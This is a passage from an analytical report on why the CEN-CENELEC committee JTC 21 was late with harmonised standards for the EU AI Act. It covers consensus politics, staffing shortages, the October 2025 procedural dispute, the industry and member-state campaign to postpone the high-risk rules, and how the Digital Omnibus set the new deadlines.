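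That makes agreement less likely as more groups take part. If each of five groups had a 95% chance of accepting a clause, independently of the others, all five would accept it 77% of the time. With 20 groups, the chance falls to 36%. Real committees can override a lone objector, and people bargain across clauses, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the effect. Hallensleben listed divisions between AI providers and deployers, large and small companies, EU and non-EU firms, and industry and civil society. These groups wanted standards that were perfect, lightweight, consistent, timely and detailed, and no text can be all of those.

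The need for near-unanimity also lets a participant who benefits from delay cause it by refusing to settle. This makes Hallensleben's complaint about self-interested stakeholders plausible, though other accounts are milder. In a September 2025 presentation to the Council of the EU, the secretariat said that consensus "does take time" and that the experts were making "an outstanding effort". But it also asked national bodies to make sure that comments were of high quality and reflected a national consensus, which suggests that some fell short. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes heated debates over working methods, participation rules and governance, so some of the time was spent arguing about procedure.

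Kilian and colleagues put more weight on who took part in the drafting. They write that large enterprises dominate the committees and that big US technology and consulting firms often make up the majority of participants. But their 23 interviews were with organisations that develop AI, so they are better evidence of how companies experienced the process than of what slowed the drafting. Kilian also sits on the board of the German AI association and runs an AI testing company.

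In 2024 Hallensleben's remedies included reminding everyone how unpleasant "common specifications" would be for all sides. The Commission can adopt these technical rules itself if the standards are missing or inadequate. By November 2025 the second deadline had passed, which strengthened the threat of common specifications, but his list of remedies no longer mentioned them. It consisted of procedural exceptions, priority treatment at CEN-CENELEC's management centre and extra secretarial help from national bodies, all meant to leave "more time for consensus building".

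### Too few people who could write

Hallensleben addressed staffing most directly in his deck for Standard Norway. He asked who has the time, the technical specialists and the knowledge of process. He then listed the talents a committee needs, including "People who can write (!)" and "People who can build consensus (!!)".

His article describes the imbalance behind this. Some experts work full-time on standards for large companies, while academics and civil society experts fit the work around other jobs and may struggle to pay for travel. Gornet found a similar imbalance in interviews. Large companies' experts tended to work in teams, while the others were often frustrated by a lack of time and money. In 2024, Seyerlein-Klug complained that too few experts, and particularly too few German ones, actually did the writing.

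The growth from 140 to about 200 direct experts did not solve this. The secretariat said many who joined were new to drafting standards, so experienced members presumably had to help them as well as do their own drafting. Late in 2025 the datasets project was still asking for contributions. AFNOR, the French standards body, was preparing EU-funded training for JTC 21 members, but in December 2025 it was still collecting views on what they needed.

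At the Copenhagen plenary that November, the Commission's representatives said the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. Hallensleben's Copenhagen slides, from about the same time, don't list that shortage as a problem, although his May slides did. Each side may have been describing what it saw most, since the Commission was reading drafts that fell short of its requirements and Hallensleben was chairing the arguments about them.

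### The October 2025 dispute

On 14 October 2025, JTC 21's working group on operational aspects agreed unanimously on the draft of EN 18286. The same day, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC began a three-day meeting where they decided that six other drafts needed a faster route.

The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee. The group would finish the six most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". Normally, the working groups would have settled the text themselves. According to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, the drafts concerned trustworthiness, datasets and bias.

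The boards also allowed JTC 21 to skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. CEN-CENELEC said that comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version of the standard, which JTC 21 would start preparing right after publication. Taken literally, this meant that an error a company pointed out during the enquiry could still appear in the published standard. JTC 21 apparently did not apply the rule this literally, because the calendar it presented in November still included comment resolution, with strict time limits.

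Several project leaders, the people in charge of individual drafts, protested in a letter. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported on 23 October that they wanted the consensus process back. They objected to "handpicked experts" finishing the texts, saying this broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. According to CMS, critics inside the committee also warned of serious unintended consequences.

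CEN and CENELEC replied the same day. They said the departure from the usual process was "exceptional" and meant to get the standards out on time, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). In their published notice, they added that the working groups would still see each draft and the public enquiry would stay open to everyone. They had also consulted the European associations that represent groups such as consumers and trade unions.

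That defence is more convincing for skipping the formal vote than for using a small drafting group. A positive enquiry already shows broad national support, so a second ballot may add little. But having a small group settle the text removes the stage at which experts work out their disagreements, and a later enquiry can't easily replace that stage.

Hallensleben is not known to have commented publicly on the letter. ETUC reported, without giving details, that he and the convenors and project leaders prepared an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account. In his Copenhagen slides a few weeks later, he listed "procedural exceptions" among the remedies that create time for consensus. Skipping a ballot could create that time, but the drafting group saved time by having fewer people agree on the text, which is hard to reconcile with his view that consensus is half of what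 the committee delivers.

The Commission backed the boards' measures. ETUC reported in December that work on the trustworthiness framework was speeding up significantly, though the texts on datasets and bias were still drafts the following July.

Outsiders can do little to check how broad the consensus was or which stakeholders delayed it. A complaint to the European Ombudsman objected that the Commission had not required CEN and CENELEC to publish who sits on JTC 21 and whose interests they represent, and that the minutes are not public. The inquiry began in the summer of 2025. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, as her office announced on 27 November 2026 in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

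## The calls to postpone the AI Act and where he stood

By spring 2025, companies were arguing that the law's deadlines should be postponed because the standards were late. They had to meet the high-risk requirements by 2 August 2026 for the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring tools, and by 2 August 2027 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The standards that would give them legal certainty would not be ready by then, and companies also need time to apply a standard once they have it.

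In *Verschlankung des AI Acts*, a position paper of 19 June 2025, the German electrical and digital industry association ZVEI compared the standards' timetable with the Act's deadlines. The original plan was to have the first standards ready at the end of 2024, 19 months before the first deadline. ZVEI now expected them about two years later, five months after that deadline and only seven months before the second. It thought industry needed 24 months to implement them.

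ZVEI also warned of a bottleneck in certification. Makers of some regulated products can assess their own conformity if they follow harmonised standards, but otherwise they must use a notified body, an officially designated independent certifier. ZVEI expected a surge of applications to these bodies if the standards weren't ready. If the dates did not change, it wanted manufacturers to be allowed to assess their own products until the standards arrived. The bottleneck is a good reason to move the Annex I date but a weak one for moving the Annex III date, because Article 43 of the Act lets most providers of Annex III systems assess their own systems whether or not standards exist, with biometric systems the main exception.

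### Complying without the standards

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier pointed out in April 2025 that the standards are voluntary, but he also said they would make compliance "much easier", according to Kroet in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*. The disagreement was therefore about how much cost and uncertainty firms should have to bear.

Some supporters of a delay went further and overstated the problem. Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, asked in October 2025, "if they can't comply, what's the point?", as Stieffatre reported in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. Firms could comply, but they would have to prove it without the presumption of conformity and might have to redo some of the work once the standards came out.

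Regnier said the Commission might offer "temporary alternative solutions", and one option was guidelines. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, which summarises a Euractiv report, describes plans for non-binding guidelines in case the standards missed even the postponed deadline. They would set out what the Commission expects of a firm, but they wouldn't shift the burden of proof.

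Common specifications would shift it, because Article 41 of the Act attaches the same presumption of conformity to them. They are also less rigid than the press often suggests by calling them "mandatory", since a provider can depart from them if it can justify its own solution as equivalent. In principle, they address most of the industry's complaint.

Yet Commission officials told EU lawmakers that they were not currently considering them, according to MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*. One likely reason is that the Commission would have had to write the texts that JTC 21's experts were still arguing about. Overruling the standards bodies is also politically risky. In *European standardization in flux*, a study of how the EU steers these bodies, Hennessy and Mügge conclude that the EU has strong means of control but may damage the legitimacy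 of European standardisation by using them.

### What a delay would cost

Opponents of postponement said it would leave people unprotected for longer. For some systems the loss of protection could be permanent, because under Article 111 a system already on the market when the requirements take effect doesn't have to comply unless its design changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in January 2027 would have had to comply from the start under the original date, but may never have to now that the date has moved to December 2027.

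Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, made this point about hiring systems to Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament (MEP), added that companies now had a reason to launch their riskiest systems early, since those carry the most obligations. There is a limit for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 in any case, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). (Soares gives 31 December 2030, but that is the date for certain large EU databases.)

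The exemption was in the Act from the beginning, so the postponement only extended it. How much the exemption matters depends partly on how authorities treat updates. Vendors change AI software often, and if authorities count many of those changes as significant, few systems will stay exempt for long.

Tying the law's start to the standards, as ZVEI wanted, would also reward slow drafting. Companies that the Act covers have experts on the committee, and every extra month of argument there would give them another month before they had to comply. By November 2025 Hallensleben was complaining about stakeholders who put their own interests first, and an open-ended link would have given them more to gain from delay, though this doesn't show that anyone stalled for that reason.

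Even discussing a pause did harm. Stieffatre reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, described a "vicious circle" in which member states put off appointing their national authorities because the rules might be postponed. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in June 2025 that the uncertainty was already making companies less willing to engage with the process.

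### Who asked for what in 2025

Bitkom asked in May for at least 24 more months for both groups of high-risk systems. In July, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Airbus, the French AI company Mistral and others had signed an open letter calling for a two-year delay.

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called it "confusing" to bring the Act into force without common standards, according to Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?*. At a meeting of EU ministers in early June, the Czech deputy industry minister, Jan Kavalírek, proposed a two-year delay for all parts of the Act not yet in force, according to Andrews's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. Poland, which then chaired the Council, wanted a narrower delay. Its secretary of state for digital affairs, Dariusz Standerski, promoted a "stop-the-clock"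 mechanism for certain parts of the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*.

Spain's digital minister, Óscar López Águeda, supported simpler rules but not deregulation. "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks," he said. He may have been rejecting a delay, but his words also describe the Commission's later proposal fairly well.

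By October the countries supporting a pause included the Czech Republic, Denmark, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal. At a summit in Berlin on 18 November, the French and German governments backed simplifying the EU's digital rules, and France's minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, supported the postponement itself, as Euronews (2025) reported.

The Commission was less consistent. In June Virkkunen said it "should not rule out" postponing parts of the Act if standards and guidelines were late. On 4 July, a month before the rules for general-purpose models took effect, Regnier told reporters that "there is no stop the clock, there is no grace period". Another spokesperson said all options remained open for the planned simplification package.

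According to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025), Commission official Yvo Volman ruled out an "overall moratorium" on 22 September. His wording left room for a partial one. The next day, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* that Virkkunen opposed delaying the Act and wanted the standards ready, but eight weeks later the Commission proposed a delay.

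### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

The Digital Omnibus on AI, proposed on 19 November 2025, originally made the start of the high-risk rules depend on a Commission decision. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the rules would apply to Annex III systems six months, and to Annex I systems twelve months, after the Commission confirmed that standards, common specifications or guidelines were available. The latest start dates were 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

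This was close to ZVEI's idea, but with a much shorter transition and a limit on how long slow drafting could delay the law. Because of that limit, the Commission's decision would matter only if it came before June 2027 for Annex III, or August 2027 for Annex I. Since guidelines counted too, the Commission could have started the transition before any standard was finished.

In its March 2026 paper *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the German AI association KI Bundesverband objected that companies can't plan around a decision whose timing is up to the Commission, and asked for fixed dates. In *Digital Omnibus*, the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, still wanted to align the deadlines with the availability of the standards.

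Parliament chose fixed dates, which its two lead committees backed in March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The committees used the Commission's latest possible dates. Both MEPs who led the work had accepted some delay the previous summer. Arba Kokalari had wanted to "stop the clock for certain parts" if the standards were late, while Michael McNamara had called a delay acceptable but worried that a long one would make the law lose momentum.

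Fixed dates removed the incentive to draft the standards slowly, but they also brought back the original risk that the law will apply, now from December 2027, before the standards are finished.

Negotiators reached a deal on 6 May 2026 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), and Parliament and the Council announced it the next day (Hogan Lovells, *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules*, 2026). Parliament adopted the text on 16 June, and it became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The final dates are the ones the committees chose, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments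 Enter Into Force*.

| Proposal or law | Annex III systems | Annex I systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Bitkom, May 2025 | August 2028 or later | August 2029 or later |
| Czech government, June 2025 | August 2028 | August 2029 |
| ZVEI, June 2025 | 24 months after the standards | 24 months after the standards |
| Commission, November 2025 | 6 months after its decision, by 2 December 2027 | 12 months after its decision, by 2 August 2028 |
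| Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Industry got 16 extra months for Annex III systems and 12 for Annex I systems, well short of the 24 that Bitkom wanted. If the cybersecurity standard appears in January 2027 as forecast, providers of Annex III systems will have less than eleven months to apply it, whereas ZVEI's rule would have given them until January 2029.

The regulation's second recital gives the "delayed preparation of standards" as a reason for the change, along with delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. Hogan Lovells adds that the EU was under considerable geopolitical pressure to lighten its digital rules.

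### Hallensleben's own position

In 2024 Hallensleben treated the Act's deadline as fixed and expected only the one for the standards to move.

His clearest statement on postponing the law is *Don't abandon our values*, an opinion piece he wrote with Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss. IAPP published the piece, and Biometric Update was quoting it by June 2025 but wrongly named IAPP as the author. Zenner and Hallensleben oppose a significant delay "without a compelling rationale" and any long-term suspension. They argue that either would prolong uncertainty for European firms, and that giving in to reported American requests to stop enforcement would be "a self-inflicted wound". But they also write that "a few more months" to prepare for the high-risk obligations "might even be imperative".

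So Hallensleben supported a short postponement, at least tentatively, but rejected the broader campaign against the Act. The authors describe their views as personal, and the wording may be as much Zenner's as Hallensleben's. Zenner told Andrews that Voss and others had warned during the negotiations that the deadlines were too short.

Zenner and Hallensleben concede in the piece that the standards "still need a lot of work", but none of their three main proposals would have produced them sooner. They want better compliance support for small companies, possibly a central digital enforcement agency, and an industrial strategy that includes "AI quality with measurable indicators", which is close to what Resaro sells.

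Sixteen months is more than "a few". But Hallensleben's forecasts slipped again after the summer of 2025, so by November someone who wanted firms to have a proper chance to prepare could reasonably have asked for more time, though there is no record that he did.

Hallensleben put a question mark after the August 2026 deadline in his Copenhagen slides. Their file name is dated 19 November 2025, the day the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and the press had already reported a leaked draft. He kept the question mark in Nicosia in January, when Parliament and the Council had not yet agreed on a new date. The question mark is best read as a note that the law might change, and it doesn't show whether he wanted it to.

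He was more definite about common specifications, which he used in 2024 as a warning to the people drafting the standards. The specifications might have helped a company left without standards. Hennessy and Mügge call this kind of pressure the "shadow of hierarchy", in which private rule-makers work under the threat that public authorities will step in. The threat works only if people believe it, and it must have become much weaker once Commission officials said they had no plans to step in.
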